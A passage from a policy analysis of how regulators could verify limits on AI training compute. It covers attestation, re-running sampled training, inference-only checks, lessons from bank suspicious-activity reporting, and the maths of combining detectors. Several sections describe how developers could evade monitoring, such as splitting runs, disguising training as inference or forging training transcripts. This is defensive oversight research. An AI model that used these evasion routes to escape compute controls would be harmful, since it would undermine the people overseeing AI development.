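The customer may be lying, so investigators next compare the answer with records that other people hold. A company that claims to run a chatbot, for example, should have users, income and internet traffic. An integrated company produces all its own technical records, so an auditor could pick customer accounts from the log and ask those customers whether the logged usage matches theirs. If there are too many jobs to examine, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with those that use the most computing.

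If the records do not settle the case, remote attestation may help. In remote attestation, a chip that supports confidential computing signs a statement of which software it loaded. This could show that the chip loaded an approved inference program without revealing what its users typed.

Attestation is already in commercial use, but it has weaknesses. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a protocol for connecting to confidential computing hardware could let a user verify a genuine server but send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Since an operator can also attack the chips physically, attestation is more useful for clearing a cloud customer than for proving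 a powerful operator innocent.

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that that model produced a particular response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. But a proof that a model produced a response does not show what the company's other chips were doing at the time.

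### Re-running part of the training

Some customers will admit they are training but claim the run is lawful. The invented company Larkspur, for example, said its 40,000 H100s were training four smaller models. The investigator then needs to find out how much training each model received. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this without repeating the whole run.

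1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the copy, which is a short code that would almost certainly be different if the weights were different. It stores the hash where the owner cannot change it, while the owner keeps the copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which includes the settings, the data in the order the model received them, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
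4. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip asks for the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint of each pair.

The result only has to be close, because tiny differences in how chips calculate make exact repetition unlikely. The method works only if it is very hard to invent a different but plausible history that ends in the same weights. If it is, an inspector can work out from the transcript how many operations the run took. A developer might try to present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that an inspector can reproduce.

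Repeating even one per cent of a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about 34 days, so an investigator who needed a faster answer would have to use a larger cluster or a smaller sample. A small sample may miss a partly false transcript. By the formula above, ten checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false stretch only if at least about a quarter of the transcript is false.

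Developers would be reluctant to give an inspector their data and weights. Under Shavit's proposal, they would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then later load the files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The inspector would learn whether the files match the hashes and whether the run follows the rules, but would not see the files. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also recommends a jointly verified data centre, along with special monitoring hardware, and describes such a scheme as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

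In 2023 the biggest unsolved problem was forgery. Researchers had already defeated an earlier version of the re-running test. Shavit's version has to withstand a developer who knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. The developer would have to submit the hashes without knowing which tests the inspectors would use, which would give the inspectors one advantage. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret.

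Another defence is to make the developer commit to the training data before the run begins. Shavit could not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its data as it trains. This gap is larger now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning makes up more of training.

Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from jobs such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from saving their weights. A classifier could reduce these exemptions by identifying chips whose workload looks like training. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

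### Inspecting the chips

Shavit argues that defeating a chip's built-in protections usually requires physical damage that an inspector could find later. The inspector would check the chip's serial number against a register of chip owners, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. A company that does not want inspectors in its building could remove the storage drives and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

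Shavit's version of the sampling formula allows for the chance that a chip did not save a copy while it was training. With a compute limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end would require around 60 chip inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 H100s and around 6,000 for an owner with ten million.

A limit of 10^25 would take more work. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

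These figures are more encouraging for a treaty that punishes violations afterwards than for a ban that aims to stop them. The calculation applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation. Inspectors could aim for a lower number of operations to catch a run earlier, as Shavit suggests, but they would then have to inspect more chips.

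Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy of its weights about once every ten days. At that rate, 95 per cent of the chips in a run would save at least one copy over 30 days, but only half would over a single week. An inspector who wanted an answer within a week would need almost twice as many inspections in that week, or chips that saved copies more often. Each time a chip paused to save a copy, it could hold up every other chip in the run.

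### Allowing only inference

If a site were legally barred from all training, investigators would only have to confirm that its chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification and contrasts it with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits.

One method is recomputation. The operator declares which model it is running, and a device on the network records what goes in and out. The verifier picks responses at random and reruns the declared model on its own machine with the same inputs. If the operator used a different model, the responses should not match. Three hundred random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a substitution that affected 1 per cent of responses.

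As with repeated training, small differences between chips prevent a perfect match. In current prototypes, about 1 per cent of the output may differ for innocent reasons. One worry is that an operator could hide a different model's work in that 1 per cent. A commenter on *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* replies that the 1 per cent applies to the tokens within each response, not to whole responses. A response of 1,000 tokens from the declared model would have about ten mismatches, while one from a different model would have far more. The verifier can also measure how unlikely each mismatch is, which makes it even harder to hide another model's work.

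Recomputation does not show what else the chips did. A chip could answer a few questions correctly and spend the rest of its time on something that never appeared in its output. Lui's definition of inference-only verification therefore includes measures to account for undeclared computation. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* explores one such measure, which resembles the memory test that Monfared and colleagues tried. The verifier fills all of a chip's spare memory with data and keeps checking that the data are still there, so a training run would have no room for its weights and intermediate results. The idea is at an early stage, and the note warns that it may contain major errors.

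The note also questions whether such clever software is necessary. Two governments could instead put the chips in one data centre and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together. That would be simple to understand, but companies would have to give up control of their chips.

Even perfect checks would allow some progress during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate data to train on later, and engineers could keep making inference more efficient. A regulator could limit the stockpiling of data by restricting what leaves the site or how companies may use it after the pause.

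Lui objects to putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not consider it useless. Training verification is arguably harder, but would allow some training to continue. If governments developed only the inference tools, they could enforce a complete halt to training at monitored sites but not a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Companies that wanted to train small, lawful models would have to use other sites, which would need a different kind of inspection.

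Supporters of starting with inference reasonably answer that governments can develop the two in sequence. Lui notes that *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would begin with inference-only checks and add verified training later. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a set of such measures might take about a year to implement. Developers might then need at least another year to find training methods that got around the measures, unless AI was rapidly speeding up their research. Governments could use that time to build stronger protections into chips.

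The sequence makes sense as long as work on training verification does not wait for the first stage to finish. It also depends on the first stage being ready, but that stage is not ready. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, work to secure the machines that would do the recomputation is not on track, and nobody has begun adversarial testing of recomputation. The company, which develops verification tools, hopes to have a complete system installed and tested by paid attackers within 18 months.

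### Who decides, and whether work stops

A cloud provider can ask questions and examine its own records under its contract with the customer. More intrusive steps need a regulator's authority, because they may expose trade secrets or stop a lawful business. If the developer and the provider are the same company or close partners, an independent auditor or the regulator should handle the case from the start.

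How quickly the investigator must decide depends on how soon the suspected run could break the law. The classifier flagged Larkspur on day 15. Even at their full published speed, 40,000 H100s starting that day would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The investigator could allow two days for answers, a week for records and ten days for re-running part of the training, and still finish before Larkspur crossed the limit. If the investigator also distrusted the readings from the first two weeks, only about 15 days would remain.

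The same chips could exceed a limit of 10^25 in less than three days. That would leave time to ask questions and look at billing records, but not much more. A lower limit therefore makes it more likely that the authorities will have to interrupt work before they know whether it is lawful.

A company can usually pause training and resume it later from a saved checkpoint, while stopping a chatbot immediately affects its users. Pausing is still expensive, because 40,000 idle H100s cost about $1.9 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Restricting Larkspur to 10,000 chips during the investigation would be a cheaper precaution. Even at full speed, those chips would need almost four months to complete 10^26 operations from scratch. If the rule forbids all training at a site, strong evidence of any training would justify stopping it at once.

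Larkspur should be able to see the grounds for suspicion, answer them and appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. But inspectors may want to keep their tests secret so that evaders cannot prepare for them. In that case, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence. The AI Futures Project proposes something similar for safety research that companies would have to publish. Under its proposal, researchers could ask auditors with full access to the records to approve further redactions. Larkspur could also ask for a re-run on a trusted cluster, which might clear it without revealing its model or the inspectors' methods.

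Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is fair for a large developer that accepted the inspection rules in advance, but it would be harsh on a cloud customer who refused to hand over code after a single high classifier score. The investigator should need stronger evidence for each more intrusive step, and a customer who refuses a step should be able to argue that the evidence was too weak. If a run is stopped over a false alarm, someone has to pay for the idle chips. Making the regulator pay would discourage careless stops, but it might also discourage justified ones.

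## What bank reporting of suspicious payments shows

The idea of making private companies monitor their customers and report suspicious ones comes largely from banking. Egan and Heim adapted their identity checks from those used by banks, and Seferis and Fist named compute structuring after a way of evading bank reporting. Like the compute proposals, the American bank reporting system combines a fixed threshold, identity checks, automatic monitoring and escalation to a report. It has run for more than fifty years, so there is evidence of what goes wrong.

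### From a cash deposit to an investigator

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would be highly useful to investigators. In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in cash, so a bank would normally have to report a $12,000 cash deposit. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how banks file these reports.

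1. The bank notices, often through an automatic alert, that the deposit exceeds $10,000.
2. It verifies the identity of the person at the counter and collects details of anyone that person is acting for.
3. It sends a currency transaction report, or cash report, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It does this whether or not it suspects anything.
4. The bank also monitors accounts for unusual activity. If transactions totalling $5,000 or more look criminal or make no sense for that customer, staff look for a reasonable explanation.
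5. If they find none, the bank files a suspicious activity report.
6. Investigators search both kinds of report in FinCEN's database. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they and other authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches that year.

A customer with $27,000 might try to avoid the cash report by depositing $9,000 at each of three branches. If all three deposits happen on one day and the bank knows they are for the same person, it has to add them together and file the report. If they happen on three different days, no daily total passes $10,000, but the bank still has to file a suspicious activity report because the pattern looks like an attempt to avoid the threshold.

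Splitting deposits to stay below the reporting threshold is a crime in itself, even if the money was honestly earned. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what it earned that day commits no offence.

Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of apparent splitting of cash transactions a year between 2019 and 2023. Many officials told GAO that the cash threshold is useful partly because criminals' efforts to avoid it expose them in other ways. A compute law could work similarly if it made deliberate splitting an offence even when each part of the training run was lawful. As in banking, the offence would have to depend on purpose, since a developer may use several cloud companies simply because none has enough chips.

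Banks only have to add up one day's cash at their own branches, whereas finding a split training run means adding up months of computing across several providers. American banks may voluntarily share information with each other, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 per cent of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025. Allowing compute providers to share information would therefore probably not be enough to find split training runs.

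Asking banks about specific suspects looks like a more promising model than relying on banks to report suspicious payments. Investigators can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold a suspect's accounts. In fiscal year 2025 they asked about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per subject. A regulator that suspected a developer could similarly ask every compute provider whether that developer is a customer.

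### Who uses the reports

Financial institutions and other filers sent FinCEN 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. The suspicious activity reports alone averaged about 13,000 a day.

Law enforcement agencies leave most cash reports unopened. GAO found that they had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, but even with those included, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during 2023. These figures are imperfect measures of use, because an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read a summary without opening the report.

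An unopened report can still be useful, because investigators search the database for names. GAO estimated that 91 per cent of agencies with direct access considered cash reports important to their work, but that 64 per cent could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

An archive of reports helps much less when nobody knows there is anything to look for, which is the main difficulty with a hidden training run. When criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, opened an investigation in fiscal year 2025, a bank or other filer had already reported something about the main subject in 88.6 per cent of cases. But only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a report, nearly always a suspicious activity report. Cash reports started about 1 per cent of all the investigations.

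The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues from such figures that most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, and that investigators should get a warrant instead. Cato also divides 5,957 FBI arrests by 28.7 million reports of all kinds to get a success rate of 0.02 per cent. This is unfair because it leaves out every other agency's arrests and counts millions of routine filings as failures. The argument about timing is stronger, and it suggests that a compute regulator should judge reports by how many training runs they reveal that the regulator didn't already know about.

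GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that complying with anti-money-laundering rules directly cost each of 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest, which supports the worry that screening rules would burden small cloud companies most.

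Part of the cost comes from automatic alerts that staff examine and dismiss. People in the industry often say that more than 90 per cent of alerts are false. FinCEN's annual figures cannot confirm this because they cover only the reports that banks filed. The true share would be hard to measure anyway, because a bank usually dismisses an alert when an employee finds a plausible explanation, and it may never learn whether that explanation was true. Researchers who test a training classifier know which jobs were training, but a provider using it on real customers, like a bank, might never learn whether it was right to dismiss an alert.

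### The "crying wolf" model

A bank that fails to report money laundering risks a large fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of how a bank responds to these incentives. In the model, the bank can pay to monitor a payment, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the payment is suspicious. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and fines the bank if it later prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

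In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000 payments are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time.

- The signal marks 9 of the 10 laundering payments as suspicious, along with 99 of the 990 lawful ones. If the bank reports only these 108, one report in 12 is correct.
- Of the 892 payments that look innocent, one is laundering. If the government investigates one unreported payment in 100, the chance that any one of them leads to a fine is about 1 in 89,200.
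- A report costs $100. Once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million, it is cheaper to report an innocent-looking payment than to risk the fine. The bank then reports all 1,000 payments, and only one report in 100 is correct.

If a bank reports every payment, the government learns nothing from the reports. A fine that is too low can have the opposite effect. If monitoring costs $10 per payment, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all when the fine is below about $231,000.

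| Fine | What the bank does | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below $231,000 | Does not monitor or report | No reports |
| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Reports suspicious payments | 1 in 12 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1 in 100 |

In general, the bank starts to report innocent-looking payments when

fine > cost of a report ÷ (chance that the payment is laundering × chance that the government investigates it)

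The formula implies that if laundering becomes more harmful, the fine should fall, because the government will investigate more. In the example, doubling the rate of investigation halves the upper limit to about $4.5 million. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which would raise the limit, and perhaps returning the money to the industry so that the fee does not become a tax.

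The early American evidence fits the model. Takáts found that banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports defensively, regardless of how suspicious a transaction was. But the attacks of September 2001 changed much else in this field, so the timing is only weak evidence that excess reports caused the fall in prosecutions.

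GAO's interviews more directly support the part of the theory about incentives. Banks can exempt some low-risk businesses from cash reports, but representatives of large and regional banks said they seldom did so, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. Banks therefore filed at least 7.5 million cash reports on petrol stations in ten years, and investigators opened only 1.5 per cent of them in 2023.

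Pressure on banks to report does not always dilute the information they provide. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how reporting changed at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected and at banks they had not. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive, because the Italian banks may not have reached that point.

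### Recent reforms

American regulators now want banks to concentrate on serious risks. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has set up a proper anti-money-laundering programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN acknowledges in the proposal that banks cannot detect every illicit payment, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported that FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal in late October.

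PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports, taking into account how long a bank has known a customer. FinCEN calculated that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 per cent and suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would lose useful information if the thresholds rose.

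The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has stayed in place long after becoming outdated. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of cash reports. Congress ordered a review by January 2022, but the Treasury had not reported its findings by July 2024. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a compute threshold would become as outdated in two years as the cash threshold did in fifty. It would miss more runs, whereas the cash threshold collected more trivial reports.

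In August, FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to it, which could make split runs harder to find. Investigators could have used a federal ownership register to connect accounts that belong to the same developer.

### Differences between payments and training runs

A compute regulator would have an easier task than investigators who handle bank reports. The earlier estimate of 700 customers with at least 1,100 H100s each was rough, but even several times that number would be far fewer than the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year, so a small staff could study each case. Investigators would also have time to act, because a large training run lasts for weeks and needs scarce chips, whereas a payment can be over in seconds.

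Banks, however, have far more cases to learn from than a compute regulator would. The FBI alone counted 2,795 convictions of people linked to bank reports in fiscal year 2025. A compute regulator would start with almost no confirmed violations, so it could not easily tell whether finding few violations in a year meant that developers were obeying the ban or that the checks were failing.

Missing a prohibited training run may also be harder to remedy than missing a suspicious payment. In fiscal year 2025, victims of online fraud reported $362.6 million in stolen money through a FinCEN programme, and its partners froze about half of it. Once a prohibited run has finished, the developer can copy the weights, and there is no equivalent of freezing the account. FinCEN can reasonably call a bank's programme effective even if it misses some illicit payments, but a ban meant to prevent a single very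 dangerous model has much less room for missed cases.

Compute providers have different incentives from banks, and it could take an enormous fine to make them report a customer. Suppose a provider thinks there is a one in ten chance that Larkspur is training illegally, and that the government would discover an unreported illegal run half the time. If the provider doesn't report, it has a one in twenty chance of a fine. Larkspur's ninety-day contract is worth about $173 million at $2 per chip-hour. If a report were certain to end the contract, and the provider could not rent the chips to anyone else, reporting would be worthwhile only if the fine were above about $3.5 billion.

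If reports were confidential and cost only $1,000 each, a fine above $2 million would lead the same provider to report even a customer with a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the law. So the same fine could produce too many reports or too few, depending on what a report costs the provider.

### Fines, filing rules and feedback for compute providers

The best solution to this problem is to fine providers for failing to follow the rules rather than for every run they miss. Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided whether to report. But a compute provider can store its telemetry, classifier scores and customers' answers, so a regulator could check whether it followed the rules. The regulator could fine a provider that ignored a high score for a week, even if the customer turned out to be innocent, and spare one that missed a run because the customer's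 workload had looked like a chatbot's throughout. Providers would then gain nothing by reporting everyone. The records would have to be secure, and a provider in close partnership with a developer would still need an outside auditor.

Routine declarations should be filed separately from reports of suspicion, so that regulators can find the few doubtful customers without searching a list of every large one. A report of suspicion should include the score, how long it lasted and what the customer said about it. In Takáts's model the government learns only that a report exists, but a regulator with these details could decide which cases to investigate first. Requiring providers to question the customer before most reports would also discourage careless filing, much as a fee would. Using any exemption for well-known inference customers has to be easier than filing a report, or providers will ignore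 the exemption, as the large banks did.

Banks have long complained that they seldom learn what happened to their reports. Congress ordered the Justice Department to supply figures on the resulting arrests and convictions, but a GAO audit found that the department had not yet done so, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. GAO later estimated that only 13 per cent of law enforcement agencies tracked their use of cash reports. A compute regulator with a few hundred cases a year could tell providers how each one ended, and they could use the results to correct their classifiers.

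This feedback would cover only the cases that someone reported. To learn about missed runs, the regulator could rent chips under another name, declare that it was using them to run a chatbot, and train a harmless model instead. If providers reported only 12 of 20 such tests, the regulator would know that the checks were missing a substantial share of undeclared training, without waiting for a real violation.

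## Where the cases agree and differ, and what combining layers achieves

The eight cases differ most in whose honesty they rely on and in how much testing they have had.

| Case | What triggers an alarm | Whom the check relies on | Evidence | How errors arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud screening (Heim and colleagues) | Readings contradict the customer's declaration | The cloud provider | Six interviews, and experiments that identified networks, not training | The classifier misreads lawful work, or a customer disguises training |
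| Reporting laws | The developer's own count passes a limit | The developer | Laws in force, but no independent technical check according to Ansari | The developer undercounts or stays silent |
| Split runs (Seferis and Fist) | Connected workloads exceed a speed or a total | Providers and their identity checks | An argument without tests | Lawful jobs are large, or nobody connects the accounts |
| Chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | The classifier's score passes the cut-off | Whoever supplies the readings | 1,404 short runs on up to eight chips | New disguises and forged readings |
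| Power meters (Kimpson and colleagues) | A building's power use has the rhythm of training | Whoever installs and seals the meter | Simulation | Lawful work is repetitive, or training is irregular |
| Declared work (Kimpson) | A chip's current differs from recordings of the declared work | Whoever supervised the recordings | 23.4 hours on one chip | Recordings are incomplete or corrupted |
| Company audits (Dean and Larsen) | The log does not add up, or a sampled project is mislabelled | The auditor, and the company for a full list of its chips | A proposal | Chips are missing from the log, or categories are vague |
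| Bank reports | Cash above $10,000, or an unusual payment | The bank | More than fifty years of use | Banks report defensively, and customers split deposits |

In most of these cases, an alarm only starts an inquiry, and a simple check on many customers comes before a more demanding check on a few. The evidence on power readings is very new. In April 2026, Ansari reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Since September, three studies have reported such rates, all from single chips or simulations.

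### How many false alarms are acceptable

Seferis and Fist would rather inspect lawful customers than miss a run, while Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Tim Fist co-wrote both papers, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Seferis and Fist expect an alarm to lead to an inspection, while Heim and colleagues are worried about reports to a regulator. It would be tolerable for cloud providers to ask a hundred unnecessary questions, but not for a regulator to receive a hundred false reports of illegal training.

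Some disagreement remains over how harmful an unnecessary investigation is compared with a missed run. Seferis and Fist treat inspections as a minor burden and missed runs as potentially very dangerous. Someone who thinks inspections expose valuable secrets, or that one more large model would do limited damage, will want far fewer alarms from the same classifier.

### One check on 2,000 workloads

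Suppose a regulator oversees 2,000 large workloads a year, of which ten are prohibited training runs (both numbers are invented). Suppose it uses a classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari, which has a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari measured these rates on 30-second windows, so applying them to whole workloads assumes that a verdict based on months of readings would be about as reliable as one based on half a minute.

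The classifier would catch 9.9 of the ten prohibited runs on average. It would also flag 61 of the 1,990 lawful workloads, so only 14 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The effect of an alarm is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the check, the odds that a given workload is prohibited are 1 to 199. Dividing 98.9 by 3.06 gives about 32, so an alarm raises the odds to 32 to 199, a probability of about 14 per cent. The alarm is strong evidence, but the probability remains low because so few workloads are prohibited.

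| Prohibited runs among 2,000 workloads | Runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 61 | 14% |
| 100 | 99 | 58 | 63% |

A ban that deters most developers would make each classifier alarm less likely to be correct, so investigators might lose patience with the classifier even though the ban was working.

Now suppose all ten developers use the most effective disguise, which cut the classifier's detection rate to 43 per cent. The classifier would catch about four of the ten runs and still raise 61 false alarms. The total would fall only from 71 to 65, so the regulator could not tell from the number of alarms that more than half the runs were going undetected.

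### What a second check adds

The regulator could add a power meter for each workload. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training windows at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Suppose for now that the two checks are independent, meaning that an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

| Rule | Runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
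|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 61 | 14% |
| Meter alone | 9.6 | 20 | 33% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 9.5 | 0.6 | 94% |
| Either alarm is enough | Almost 10 | 80 | 11% |

If the regulator requires both checks to flag a workload, the rates multiply. Together they catch 0.989 × 0.96, or 95 per cent, of the prohibited runs and wrongly flag 0.0306 × 0.01, or 0.03 per cent, of the lawful workloads. If one flag is enough, only about four in 10,000 prohibited runs escape both checks, but either check can wrongly flag a lawful customer.

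Requiring both also saves work, because the regulator needs to analyse the meter readings of only the 71 workloads the classifier flagged. Under the other rule, it must run both checks on all 2,000.

The drawback of requiring both alarms is that an evader has to defeat only one, and can choose whichever is easier to fool. If a disguise cuts the classifier's detection rate to 43 per cent and leaves the meter unaffected, requiring both alarms catches four runs, while accepting either catches 9.8. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader facing several layers of monitoring must evade all of them at once, and that the costs of doing so add up. This is true only if one alarm is enough to start an investigation.

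A single classifier that uses two forests in sequence can have the same weakness. Kimpson gives a window a training score of zero if the first forest classifies it as non-AI work, so training misclassified as a physics simulation never reaches the second.

Kimpson's experiment ran the declaration check and a training classifier on the same recordings, which makes it a small, real test of combining checks. Both detected all 188 hidden episodes. The classifier raised three false alarms during 28 minutes of declared text generation, when the declaration check raised none. The declaration check raised one during 8.35 hours of idling, when the classifier raised none. Requiring both alarms would have removed all four false alarms without missing any episodes. This is encouraging, although 28 minutes of text generation is a short test.

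The two detectors also gave more information together than separately. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the declaration check raised an alarm almost the whole time, while the classifier did not raise one. A provider could respond to that combination by asking the customer for a new declaration. If both raised alarms, the provider would have good reason to send an inspector.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the opposite approach, in which either alarm is enough, when they added their rule for light fine-tuning. The rule raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, which would mean 12 to 50 more false alarms a year among 1,990 lawful workloads. Better detection would justify that increase if investigators began by asking questions, but it would be harder to justify if each alarm stopped a customer's work.

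### Clear, investigate or act

The regulator can apply different rules to different cases. Together, the classifier and the meter sort the 2,000 workloads into four groups, again assuming that the two are independent and that no workload is disguised.

| Result | Workloads | Prohibited runs among them | Chance that a workload is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in alarm | 10 | 9.5 | 94% |
| Classifier only | 61 | 0.4 | 0.7% |
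| Meter only | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,910 | 0.004 | 0.0002% |

If the classifier flags a customer and the meter does not, the customer is about as likely to be breaking the rule as one nobody has checked. This matters when investigators are scarce. A team that can handle 30 cases a year would find about four prohibited runs if it picked cases at random from the classifier's 71 alarms. If it started with the workloads that both the classifier and the meter flagged, it would find 9.5 and have time for another 20 cases.

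Two cut-offs are therefore more useful than one. The regulator clears a workload if the chance that it is prohibited is below the lower cut-off. If the chance is above the upper cut-off, the regulator acts at once, for example by restricting the customer's chips. Investigators examine the cases in between.

The costs determine where the cut-offs should be. Let p be the chance that a workload is prohibited, K the cost of investigating it and M the cost of missing a prohibited run. Investigating costs K whether or not the customer is guilty. Leaving the workload alone costs nothing if it is lawful and M if it is not, which averages p × M. Investigating is cheaper when K is less than p × M, so the rule is:

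investigate if p > K ÷ M

This assumes that an investigation always finds the run in time to prevent the harm. If it succeeds only half the time, the cut-off doubles.

The same rule works for stronger measures if their costs replace K. Suppose questioning a customer and checking its records costs $10,000. Restricting the invented company Larkspur to 10,000 of its 40,000 chips during a 19-day investigation would cost about $27 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cut-offs then depend on M, whose value is unknown.

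| Cost of missing a run | Question the customer if p is above | Restrict its chips if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01% | 27% |
| $1 billion | 0.001% | 2.7% |
| $100 billion | 0.00001% | 0.027% |

If a missed run costs $1 billion, the regulator should clear the 1,910 workloads that set off neither check, question the 80 customers with one alarm, and restrict the ten with two. At $100 billion, it should question everyone and restrict the chips of anyone with a single alarm, which goes further than Seferis and Fist suggest. At $100 million, a classifier alarm that the meter does not confirm would not justify a restriction, because 14 per cent is below the cut-off. This is closer to the cautious approach of Heim and colleagues.

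Legislators should make this judgement, because a cloud provider would set its cut-offs too high: it bears much of the burden of bothering customers but little of the harm from a dangerous model. If the regulator can carry out only 30 investigations a year, it has to raise the lower cut-off until the caseload fits, and some cases worth investigating will be missed.

A classifier's score has to be adjusted for the base rate before it can be used as p in this rule. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their data so that training and other work counted equally, so a score of 0.8 means odds of about 4 to 1 if training is as common as everything else. When prohibited runs are outnumbered 199 to 1, the same score gives odds of 4 to 199, or a probability of about 2 per cent. The score would have to be about 0.85 to pass a cut-off of 2.7 per cent. A regulator would have to recalculate the required score whenever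 its estimate of the base rate changed.

Choosing a cut-off by false-alarm rate alone can produce a detector that flags windows on very little evidence. Kimpson set each detector's cut-off at the 95th percentile of the scores for lawful windows. The classifier scored 98.8 per cent of those windows at exactly zero, so its cut-off was also zero. A vote from one of the 500 trees in the second forest was then enough to flag a window of AI work. Kimpson warns that small changes in lawful work could therefore shift the alarms.

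### When one failure defeats several checks

All the calculations for two checks assumed that the checks were independent, which is rarely realistic because the same disguise may defeat both. Light fine-tuning mixed with inference was the hardest case for the classifier that reads chip counters and for the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used. A better sensor helps, but the disguise removes much of what both instruments detect.

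Suppose all ten developers used a disguise that cut the classifier's detection rate to 43 per cent and the second check's to 48 per cent. If the errors were still independent, flagging runs that set off either check would catch seven, and flagging only those that set off both would catch two. If every run that evaded the second check also evaded the classifier, flagging runs that set off either would catch fewer than five, no more than the second check would catch alone.

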